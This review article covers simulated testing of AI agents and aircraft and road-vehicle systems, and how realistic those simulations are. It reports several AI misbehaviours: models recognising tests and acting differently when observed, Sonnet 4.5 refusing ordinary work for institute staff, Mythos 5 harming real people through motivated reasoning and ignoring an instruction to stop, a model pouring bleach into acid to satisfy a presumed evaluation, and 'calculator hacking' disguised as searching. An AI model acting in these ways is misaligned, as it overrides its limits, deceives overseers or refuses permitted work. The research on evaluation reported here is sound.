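Most AI agents run on a language model, a system that reads and writes text, so their surroundings in a simulated test are mostly text, such as user messages, file contents and replies from software tools. Testers can easily have a second language model write this text, but they have no equivalent of the flight recordings and tolerances that engineers use to check a flight simulator. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the simulated environments that developers use to train and test agents. It concludes that methods for checking whether an environment works correctly are well established, but that there is too little research on how to measure its fidelity.

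### One test from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, examined whether an agent working inside an AI company would sabotage AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which covered three models from the developer Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

For each scenario, the researchers chose the purpose of the research (such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself), the work involved (such as writing training examples), whether the research would change the model being tested or a different one, and whether the agent would work alone or with a user. They told the model in its instructions that it was a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used internally at Anthropic. They copied the model's tools from the real product after inspecting the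 requests that the product sends.

A second model, called the evaluator, wrote the user's messages and made up the result whenever the model being tested ran a command or opened a file. The evaluator could also rewind the conversation and try another approach, for instance if the tested model refused to help or wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

A model could covertly sabotage the work by writing poor training examples. A grading model read the record of each run, along with notes on what good work and sabotage would look like in that scenario, and people reviewed a sample of the runs it flagged. Every run they reviewed was a false alarm, so the researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models.

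Two of the models often openly refused to do the research, and they sometimes did the same in real work. One of them, Sonnet 4.5, twice refused to help the institute's own staff, once when a researcher wanted help formatting the text of these scenarios.

The lack of sabotage is reassuring only if the models would behave the same way in a real company, and some of them had doubts about whether this one was real. When it could reason in writing before acting, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3 per cent of cases, and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, did so in 17.1 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read its reasoning. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it.

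### Is it the task or the surroundings?

A simulated test may look suspicious to a model because the surroundings seem artificial, as when a tool is too convenient or a user doesn't write like a person. The task itself may also look suspicious if it is odd. For example, few people today ask an AI agent to alter the values of the model that will replace it.

Testers can make the surroundings more realistic, but a dangerous task will still be unusual. Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task undermines a test less, because the same task would make the model just as suspicious in real work. This argument holds only if the model encounters such tasks in deployment.

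To separate the two causes, the researchers collected records of the institute's staff using Claude Code for their normal work. A language model summarised each task, and the researchers ran the tasks again in the simulated set-up, so the tasks were real and only the surroundings were simulated. They showed models one real record and one simulated record and asked which came from a test. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and most models did worse than chance.

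When the researchers used the sabotage scenarios instead of everyday tasks, the models identified the tests much more accurately, often citing the high stakes. These models therefore recognized tests more from the task than from the surroundings. The comparison is flawed because all the real records came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated records of its own work. Differences in style between models could have helped or misled them.

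### Making a test harder to recognise

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried two ways to make such tests more convincing. In critique refinement, the evaluator drafts several versions of each message or tool result. A copy of the model under test criticises the drafts, the evaluator revises them, and the copy picks the one that looks most like real use. The other method runs the model inside the actual coding software that its developer supplies, but the evaluator still makes up the results of the model's commands.

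To measure realism, the researchers showed a model a simulated test and a record of real use, then asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test about half the time.

| Model | Chose the original test | Chose the test with critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

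The tests improved for every model, but Opus 4.8 still chose the real record 93 per cent of the time. In another set of tests, on coding, using the real software raised the figure from 9 to 21 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2 to 3 per cent for Opus 4.8. Combining the methods worked better than using either alone.

Many of these scenarios were unusual, so the task could account for some of the remaining gap. To test this, the researchers used the institute's approach and re-created 50 real coding tasks. Even then, neither method alone got Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to choose the simulation even 20 per cent of the time, which means the models could still recognise it from its surroundings. The institute's earlier result was much closer to chance, but it came from older models and a different set-up, so it is hard to say how much better models have become at spotting imitations.

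Critique refinement also made models mention tests less often, but the number of mentions can be a misleading measure of how often models recognize tests. Opus 4.8 made fewer mentions of tests but could still pick out nearly every one when asked. Counting mentions probably underestimates recognition, but asking a model directly probably overestimates it, because the model learns from the question that one of the records is a test.

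Greater realism also changed what the tests measured. The evaluator strayed from the intended scenario, most of all in tests of GPT-5.5, where the score for keeping to the test's purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73. Sonnet 4.6 refused blatant requests for harm in the original tests but went along with some harmful requests when they were part of routine work for a plausible boss. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the more realistic tests, partly because they no longer contained the blunt provocations it had reacted to. When the researchers instead used similar computing power to run longer tests, they found more bad behaviour, but the tests looked less realistic.

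Critique refinement also lets a copy of the model being tested help design the test. The researchers saw no sign that any model exploited this, but they did not investigate it.

Both this study and the institute's measure how real a test looks to a model, which is like asking pilots whether a simulator feels like the aircraft. Neither shows whether a more convincing test better predicts what the model will do in deployment.

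### Does suspicion change what a model does?

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks in which following an innocent instruction would cause harm. In one, a colleague asks a laboratory robot to put everything that needs cooling into the fridge. One item is a *Salmonella* culture, which doesn't belong there. In some versions the model only answered questions about what a robot should do, and in others it controlled a simulated robot step by step.

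Three of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and Alt could read their full reasoning. They all acted unsafely less often when their reasoning suggested that they suspected a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely 24 per cent of the time when its reasoning suggested suspicion and 39 per cent of the time when it did not. If suspicion makes models more careful, simulated tests will understate how dangerous the models are in real use.

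But suspicion may not explain the whole difference, because it appeared in 19 per cent of the runs in which the model gave a single answer and 6 per cent of those in which it worked step by step, and models were safer when giving a single answer anyway. To measure the effect of suspicion itself, researchers would have to add a clue that the scenario is a test to randomly chosen runs. Suspicion also didn't always make models safer. In one run, DeepSeek's model reasoned that it was in a simulated test, guessed that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured bleach into acid.

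The form of the test mattered far more. Across the six models, the share of unsafe runs rose from 14 per cent when they answered questions about an imagined robot to 47 per cent when they controlled the simulated one. For DeepSeek's model it rose from 2 to 80 per cent. The three models without open weights showed no measurable increase. A test that only asks a model what it would do can therefore greatly underestimate how often some models act unsafely, even if they don't detect that they are being tested.

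### Real people mistaken for part of a test

In July 2026, during one of the institute's tests of computer-security skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people unconnected to the test. In its reasoning, it described them as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the model had good grounds for that belief. The researchers re-created the situation with imitation tools and edited the model's notes to include evidence that one of these people was real.

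The evidence changed the model's answers much more than its actions. After about four additions, when asked, Mythos 5 usually said that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the limits of its task. After 16 additions, it still continued in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction to stop, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The model often gave poor reasons for thinking the person was simulated. For example, it found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in a software project and concluded that the project's maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. The researchers found 15 kinds of invalid reason, all supporting the conclusion that the person wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning" because the conclusion allowed the model to finish its task. They suspect the cause is training that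 rewards finished tasks, but they had no details of the training to check.

The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Most of the models considered, in more than half of their runs, whether the internet services were simulated, and all but one concluded more often that they were real. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24 per cent of runs, and the others in fewer than 10 per cent. GPT-6 Astra was right, and this made its results difficult to use. The researchers left it out of their re-creation of the July incident because they could not tell how it would act if it believed the people were real.

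A model that recognises a simulation may do things it would avoid in real life because it thinks nobody can get hurt, in which case the test overstates the danger. It may also behave better than usual because it thinks someone is examining its conduct, and the test then understates the danger. Anthropic's later models took fewer unauthorised actions than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

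They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that everything is simulated. The July incident supports this advice, because the model behaved badly while wrongly claiming that everything was simulated.

### Simulated customers

A simulation can also distort a test by making the work easier or harder. τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent is given the company's rules, along with tools for reading and changing the company's database. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. A program then checks whether the final database is exactly right and whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

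In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested one agent on the shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. If two developers tested their agents with different simulated customers, a difference that large could put the worse agent ahead.

Seshadri and colleagues also had people play the customer in 18 tasks. On the hardest ones, where the agent had failed all five attempts with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of five attempts, it succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers had sorted the tasks by only five attempts each, and a task that the agent failed five times partly through bad luck will tend to go better later.

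The agent also did worse with some groups. It succeeded 39.4 per cent of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), compared with 50.6 per cent for speakers of Standard American English. Results with simulated customers also predicted its performance less accurately for AAVE speakers.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which covered all 165 tasks and compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers, again using one agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as the customer, succeeding up to 77.8 per cent of the time. These simulated customers were easier to serve because they tended to give all their details at once and stay polite when things went wrong. About 29 per cent of people's messages were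 short, compared with 1 per cent of one popular model's.

Asking a model to act more like a person does not easily fix this. When the researchers wrote such instructions based on their own findings, the simulated customer became more lifelike in some ways but less so overall, and its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

The program that grades τ-bench is another source of error. People playing the customer thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6 per cent of the conversations the program marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 per cent of those it marked as successes. The customers may be wrong, since they can't see the database, but the program can't distinguish a polite refusal from a partly completed task.

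*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a finding that agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of airline tasks. An agent can pass this way whenever the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged. The simulated customer may also depart from its instructions without anyone noticing. *UserProxyBench* (2026) found that the most common failure hardly shows in the agent's score, so it adds a separate score for how well the customer follows its instructions.

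The people in both experiments were study participants acting from a script. Testing with them, like giving pilots a final test in a better simulator, is more informative than comparing one imitation with another, but it is still not deployment. Real customers, with their own money at stake, may be more persistent or give up sooner.

### Checking predictions against real use

Two studies do compare simulated results with deployment, which is the closest equivalent to testing simulator-trained pilots in the aircraft.

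*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, July 2026) describes how OpenAI replays real conversations to test a new model before release. The researchers take conversations between people and an earlier version of ChatGPT, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply. A grading model counts various kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the researchers use the rate of each kind to predict its rate after release. Once the new model is released, they repeat the count on its real conversations.

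They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84 per cent of the time. OpenAI also had a conventional test made up of prompts that had caused trouble before. For the kinds of misbehaviour it covered, the conventional test was right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance, while replay was right 92 per cent of the time.

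Predicting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. But it was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed substantially.

The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live system. They estimate that their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly. As with a flight simulator, small faults in the equipment can matter a lot for one particular task.

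This is the strongest evidence so far that a simulated test can predict deployment, but it has several weaknesses. The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but only after the model's release, and they made the predictions for earlier models in hindsight. The same model also graded misbehaviour in both the replay and real use, so if it misses some kind of deception in both, the prediction will look accurate. Experiments on pilots have the same problem when two flight simulators share an error.

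Replay also provides little information about very rare failures. If a disaster happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one.

Replayed conversations are hard to recognise as tests. When researchers asked a model to sort records into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. In separate work, Ahlqvist and colleagues combined replay with ordinary testing in a method called LURE, which replays a record of an agent's real work and adds the test question at the end.

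Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their work depends on files, networks and other software that change over time. Williams and colleagues tried to replay agents' work using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with a coding agent. A language model imitated the agent's tools, with access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network connections. A judging model mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, up from 11.6 per cent when the imitating model lacked these resources. This measures how real the replay looks, but the researchers also compared behaviour. When they replayed a model's own past work with that same model, it misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones, though this is easier than predicting how a new model will behave.

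Outside testers don't have a developer's private records, so the researchers also tried a public collection of older chats. The typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to separate common problems from rare ones.

The other comparison with deployment comes from Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) studied four versions of a customer-service agent that the bank had already used. They graded 250 simulated conversations and 1,000 real ones for each version by the same five criteria. Versions that scored well in simulation also tended to score well with real customers, but there were only four versions, and random scores would put four in the right order one time in 24.

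The bank then used simulation to choose improvements and tried the chosen agents on real customers alongside the existing ones. The first new agent raised the share of cases that customers finished without asking for a human by 4.9 percentage points and a satisfaction score that runs from −100 to 100 by 36.69 points. Later the researchers screened 29 configurations of cheaper or different models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The one they picked raised the share of cases finished without a human by another 8.82 percentage points.

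These trials show that simulation helped the bank find better agents, or at least did not stop it from doing so. They can't show how many good candidates the simulation rejected, because those were never tested with customers. Airline records have the same gap, because pilots who fail a check don't fly passengers. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator, so independent replication would be valuable.

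### When the surroundings change

Replaying last month's work as a test relies on next month's work being similar. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it isn't. The researchers examined agents' successful attempts at tasks done by typing commands into a computer, to find what each attempt relied on. Then they changed that one thing without telling the agent. For instance, if a solution saved its results in a certain folder, they might make the folder read-only. The agent could still succeed by restoring its permission to write there.

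The researchers kept a changed task only if the old solution failed, a revised one worked, and a capable model solved it at least once. Seven models then tried both the original and changed versions.

| Set of tasks | Average success, original | Average success, changed |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| TB-Lite | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 56.2% | 39.8% |

Models that did well on the original tasks did not always cope best with the changes. Telling an agent what had changed recovered much of the lost performance. The agents had often come across signs of the change by themselves, but the weaker ones kept repeating the approach that had failed, or gave up. Surprised pilots have a similar difficulty when they can see that something is wrong but can't work out what.

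The drop in success shows that a good score in fixed surroundings can depend on details that nobody thought to test. It does not show how often agents will fail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose changes that would defeat a known solution. Training agents on altered tasks made them better at handling changes they had not met before. Varied practice did not clearly do the same for the pilots in Landman's experiment, but the agents had an easier test because the same software generated the changes for both training and testing.

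## AI systems assessed in aviation and road-vehicle simulators

NATS, the main provider of air traffic control in the UK, has tested two experimental AI agents on a version of the exam its trainees take. Most testers of AI agents have to create both the simulated environment and the marking scheme, but air traffic control already has both because trainee controllers learn and take exams in simulators.

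### The trainee controllers' exam

A trainee controller at NATS starts with a five-month course that includes about 30 simulator exercises, set in a fictional block of airspace called Medway. The trainee gives instructions by radio to someone playing the pilots, and must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe rebuilding these exercises for AI agents. Developers could run the practice exercises as often as they liked, but the researchers kept the three exam exercises hidden.

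Each exam exercise lasted 30 minutes. An instructor watched the agent, graded each skill on a four-point scale and wrote down the reasons. A certified assessor then read the reports and judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every skill to pass.

One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing controllers and instructors. The other, Falcon, searches for efficient flight paths that keep aircraft apart and get them to the right exit point. Neither is a language model, so evaluation awareness is not a concern.

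| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling (giving effective instructions) | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination (handing aircraft over as agreed) | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

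Both agents failed on safety, although the assessor's comments record no case where either let aircraft get too close. Controllers must ensure separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft safely apart even if something unexpected happens and nobody gives another instruction.

When an aircraft is climbing towards the height of another that will cross its path, a computer may predict that the two will pass seven miles apart, but a slow pilot or a change of wind could bring them closer. A careful controller first clears the climbing aircraft only to 1,000 feet below the other, and lets it continue climbing once they have passed. The assessor counted six occasions when Hawk failed to ensure separation, and one unsafe instruction. A program that counted only aircraft coming too close would have recorded no safety failures for either agent.

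Hawk's developers used the written criticism to improve the system. Three aircraft had missed their agreed exit heights in the first round, so the developers gave those heights higher priority, and in the second round every aircraft left at the agreed height. The assessor had also criticised Hawk's planning as too short-term, so the developers changed its rules to spot conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. However, the retest seems to have used the same three exercises, so some of the improvement may be specific to them.

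In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, an industry magazine interview, Richard Cannon of NATS says one agent failed the first round because its developers had to limit how far ahead it planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. He concludes that the problem was processing power, not the agent's method. That is useful to the developers, but the failing result was still correct, because an agent that cannot plan well at the speed of real traffic is not ready to control it.

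Carvell and colleagues also checked whether instructors agree when they grade a machine. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 half-hour recordings, some of human trainees and some of agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, and they agreed about as much on agents as on people. The correlation between Delta's evaluators was lower, at 0.38, though they used a different marking scheme. A correlation of 0.59 is high enough to separate strong performances from weak ones, but a borderline grade could depend on the instructor.

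The exam was narrower for the agents than for people. The agents sent instructions through software instead of speaking on the radio, and the researchers did not grade communication or human factors, such as how a trainee recovers from mistakes. The researchers also fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so the coordination grade covered only whether an agent kept to agreements, not whether it could negotiate them.

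After this exam, human trainees must also qualify on a specific sector of real airspace, and UK controllers must then work at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified, according to *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026). Procter and Rouncefield watched and interviewed controllers at work. They found that controllers trust a newly qualified colleague because of the training, but work more cautiously and formally with that person than with someone they know well. An agent could earn at most this initial trust by passing the exam.

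There is little sign of further exam rounds. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) reports five mature agents, but only Hawk and Falcon had taken the exam. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) presents another agent, Mallard, which had yet to be fully evaluated. NATS's March 2026 update, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace*, reports two prizes for the project but no new exam results.

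### Checking the digital twin

The agents took the exam in a digital twin, a simulation that researchers build from a real system's data and can update with new data. This one covers the high-altitude airspace controlled from the London Area Control Centre. Pepper and colleagues built it from records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, controllers' instructions and the weather.

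The twin can replay recorded traffic, or let an agent control one sector while the aircraft outside it follow their recorded paths. Once an aircraft enters the agent's sector, the twin has to calculate its movements, because the agent may give different instructions from the original controller. It starts from a standard model of how each type of aircraft climbs and descends, then varies the speed, thrust and drag to match the range seen in past flights. The same instruction can therefore produce a different descent each time, as it does with real aircraft.

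To test the calculations, the researchers started the twin from real traffic in one week of July 2019, gave it the controllers' actual instructions and compared its most likely prediction with what the aircraft did. These are the average errors for descending Boeing 737-800s:

| Quantity | Standard model | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 23.0 knots | 16.8 knots |
| Rate of descent | 1,009 feet per minute | 566 feet per minute |

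The twin is clearly better than the standard model, but if an error of 566 feet per minute lasted two minutes, the predicted height would be wrong by more than the 1,000 feet that controllers must keep between aircraft. Because errors can be this large, assessors want agents to ensure separation and not rely on predicted paths. A full flight simulator has to match airspeed within 3 knots in the take-off test, but its engineers know the aircraft's weight and the pilot's control movements, which the twin has to work without.

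A twin used to train an agent needs to produce a realistic variety of flights more than it needs to predict each flight exactly. The researchers therefore also compared how long real and simulated 737s took to finish their descent. The share of aircraft that had finished by any given time differed between the two groups by at most about 16 percentage points. Regulators have not set a threshold for such comparisons, so nobody can yet say whether this is close enough.

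The exam exercises needed a different check because Medway is fictional and has no real traffic. Its aircraft have to behave like those in the college's simulator, or a conflict the instructors designed might disappear. The researchers replayed trainees' logged instructions in the twin and compared the aircraft's positions with the college's records. Instructors judged that differences of up to 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet were unlikely to change the conflicts. Between 92 and 100 per cent of aircraft stayed within those limits in each exam exercise, and the researchers checked the others by hand.

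This is good evidence that the agents faced the same problems as human trainees. But it compares one simulator with another, so it does not show that an agent that does well in the exam would cope with real aircraft. Carvell and colleagues plan future exercises with the more variable aircraft, which would test this better.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out what it would take to show that the twin is good enough for training and testing agents. It splits the argument into four stages: the recorded data, the twin's copy of the data, the predicted flight paths and the agents' use of them. Each stage depends on the one before. For example, if NATS's records label an instruction to "descend when ready" as "descend now", the simulated aircraft will descend too early even if the flight model is perfect. Researchers can tell errors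 in the data from errors in the flight model by replaying the data before predicting anything.

When Keane and colleagues wrote, the twin could not simulate holding patterns, and it treated an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. They do not yet claim to have shown that the twin is accurate enough for its purpose, and their argument does not cover whether an agent would be safe to use.

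The project plans a live shadow trial, in which an agent will receive real traffic data as it arrives but won't control any aircraft. This would test whether the agent can handle messy data and keep up with it. It would be a weaker test of the agent's decisions, because the aircraft would follow the human controller's instructions, and whenever the agent chose a different one, nobody could observe what it would have led to.

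### Emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 73 emergencies in two light aircraft, the single-engined Cessna 172S and the twin-engined Piper PA-44. Each model acted as the pilot monitoring, reading instruments and setting switches through software tools, while an imaginary captain flew the aircraft.

The simulation's rules came from each aircraft's handbook. A model could turn off a fuel valve, for instance, but could not declare a fire out, because the fire went out only after the model had taken the required steps. To succeed, a model had to reach every goal without ever breaking a safety rule, and a dangerous action still counted against it if it corrected the action later. Each model tried every task three times.

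These are the results for the four best models and the weakest:

| Model | Completed safely | Broke no safety rule | Succeeded in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6% | 97.3% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 99.5% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 58.9% | 90.4% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 96.3% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.3% | 79.9% | 2.7% |

The second column of figures is easy to misread because a model can avoid breaking rules by doing too little. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never broke a rule, but it didn't finish handling two-fifths of its emergencies. In two-thirds of failed runs across all the models, the model achieved the most important goals, such as restarting an engine, but missed some of the remaining steps.

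Electrical-fire exercises were especially hard, and nine of the 12 models never completed one successfully. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro turned off most of the electrical system and used the extinguisher but left the standby battery on. The fire warning stayed lit. The model read the warning repeatedly and decided that it "might just stay lit until we reset things". It then opened the air vents, restored the power and ended the exercise with the fire still burning.

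Yuan and colleagues examined 557 failed runs by four models. In 54 per cent of them, the model was inconsistent, usually by leaving out a step that it had carried out in another run of the same scenario. In 39 per cent, it gave a reason for departing from the handbook. These reasons often made sense in general, such as keeping equipment switched off after an electrical fire, but were wrong for that aircraft. (A run could have more than one kind of failure.)

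The models worked from memory, without a handbook or checklist. A real assistant would probably have the handbook, which should prevent many mistakes about a particular aircraft. It might help less with skipped steps, since the models evidently already had many of them in memory. The results are therefore better evidence of what models recall and how reliably they act on it than of how well a finished cockpit assistant would work. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.6 Sol.

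The researchers checked the simulated cockpit against the handbooks but not against an aircraft. They confirmed that a program that did nothing scored zero on every task and that a correct solution got full marks. This avoids the problem in τ-bench, where agents could pass some tasks by doing nothing. In a real aircraft, however, an electrical fire might go out before the last switch is off, or keep burning afterwards. As the European simulator rules define the terms, the researchers have verified the cockpit but not validated it, and they warn that good results would not establish that a model is safe in real flight.

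### An AI assistant in a simulator and a Learjet

Stanford University and the US Air Force Test Pilot School have tested an AI assistant both in a simulator and in the air. When something goes wrong, the assistant, which runs on an iPad, searches manuals and checklists and gives the pilot guidance within seconds (Beach, *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*). Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues had earlier connected a similar assistant to a desktop flight simulator, where it combined the aircraft's manuals with live flight data and the weather (*LeRAAT*, 2025).

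The team first used a research simulator with six-axis motion, where it could stage failures too dangerous to try in flight. Then 24 test pilots flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios, with and without the assistant. The researchers wanted to know how the assistant affected the pilots' workload, decisions and ability to diagnose confusing failures.

Beach's article appeared while the researchers were still analysing the results, so it does not show whether the assistant helped or whether results in the simulator matched those in the Learjet. To compare the two settings, researchers would need to give similar pilots the same failures in both and see whether the assistant saved as much time in each. They would also have to vary which flight came first, because pilots may do better on their second flight through practice.

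If the results agreed, the team would have more reason to trust the simulator on failures they cannot try in the air. The evidence would still be indirect, because the failures that are safest to stage in a Learjet may be the ones where pilots need the least help. Another limitation is that the pilots were test pilots, as in Boeing's early trials of the 737 MAX. An airline crew might trust the assistant too readily or be too busy to use it.

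### Simulation as evidence for driverless vehicles

A developer of driverless vehicles can run many of the same tests in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads. New international rules require evidence from all three. A forum hosted by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent human driver, and may use simulations as evidence only if it has validated them.

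The rules differ from those for flight simulators, where a regulator compares each machine with published tolerances. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, the rules take a "safety assurance" approach instead of setting fixed measures of performance. The manufacturer must manage safety throughout the vehicle's life, submit to independent audits and present a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough. That argument includes the credibility of the manufacturer's simulations.

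UNECE's guidelines for validating automated driving list five properties for assessing a simulation. Capability is what the simulation can do, and accuracy is how closely it reproduces real data. Correctness is whether its data and algorithms are sound, and usability concerns the training and experience its users need. Fitness for purpose is whether the simulation suits the system being tested and the conditions in which that system will drive. For example, a simulation could reproduce braking on a dry road almost perfectly and still be unfit for testing a vehicle that will drive in snow.

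This approach is flexible, which helps because driverless systems and their simulators vary far more than airliner cockpits do. But it also requires more judgment from regulators. An inspector can see at once whether a flight simulator is within its tolerances, while two competent auditors may disagree about whether a simulated pedestrian is realistic enough. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists draft guidance that explains how to assess a simulation's credibility but adds no new obligations.

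The legal position in late 2026 depends on the country. The forum adopted identical rules under two agreements. Under the first, which dates from 1958, a vehicle made in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement. They backed the second set of rules, which each country has to put into its own law. Connected Automated Driving expected the rules to take effect about a month after the forum published its decision, but in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the secretary of the UN working party gives a date of January 2027, which is probably more reliable.

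Even a good match between simulation and track leaves a lot of uncertainty. The most important error is a run that is safe in simulation but would be dangerous in reality. If a manufacturer repeats 100 randomly chosen safe simulated runs on a track and all are safe there too, the true rate of this error could still be as high as 3 per cent, or 30,000 runs in a million. Track tests are also easiest to arrange for simple situations with one or two other vehicles, so they provide less evidence about crowded junctions, where a simulation is more likely to be wrong.

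The rules therefore also require manufacturers to monitor vehicles on the road, record data and report safety problems. If a simulation predicts that a vehicle will brake hard once every 1,000 kilometres, the manufacturer can check that prediction against data from a fleet within days and correct the simulation before using it to approve the next version of the software. Serious crashes are too rare to check this quickly, so the manufacturer will have to rely on the simulation's predictions about them for much longer.

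## The argument for licensing AI systems the way pilots are licensed

An examiner can't look inside a pilot's brain, so regulators base their trust on the pilot's training and how well the pilot flies when tested. In *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, a 2020 opinion article in Aviation Week, Mark Roboff argues that regulators could come to trust a neural network in much the same way. A neural network is software that learns a task from data by adjusting a large set of numbers called weights. Roboff worked for the technology company DXC and chaired a committee of more than 500 engineers and researchers that was writing a standard for certifying AI in aviation.

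To certify aircraft software under existing rules, engineers normally show how the code meets each requirement. Roboff points out that they can't do this with a neural network, because nobody wrote its weights by hand and reading them doesn't explain what it does. Examiners can't assess a pilot by reading brain activity either, so aviation relies on ground school, flight school and the check flight. Roboff compares ground school to the data used to train the network, and the check flight to the simulators and procedures used to test it.

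The article does not specify how good the data and the simulators must be. The committee later published SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a review of why existing standards fall short. Roboff had hoped for a finished route to certification by autumn 2022, but regulators have moved more slowly. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and had not yet answered the public comments by September 2026.

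### Testing AI like a new aircraft

Aviation also has long experience of testing new aircraft. In *The Right Stuff for AI*, O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, recommends that AI developers learn from it by testing systems on realistic tasks, taking account of the people who will operate them, and widening the range of tested conditions in small steps.

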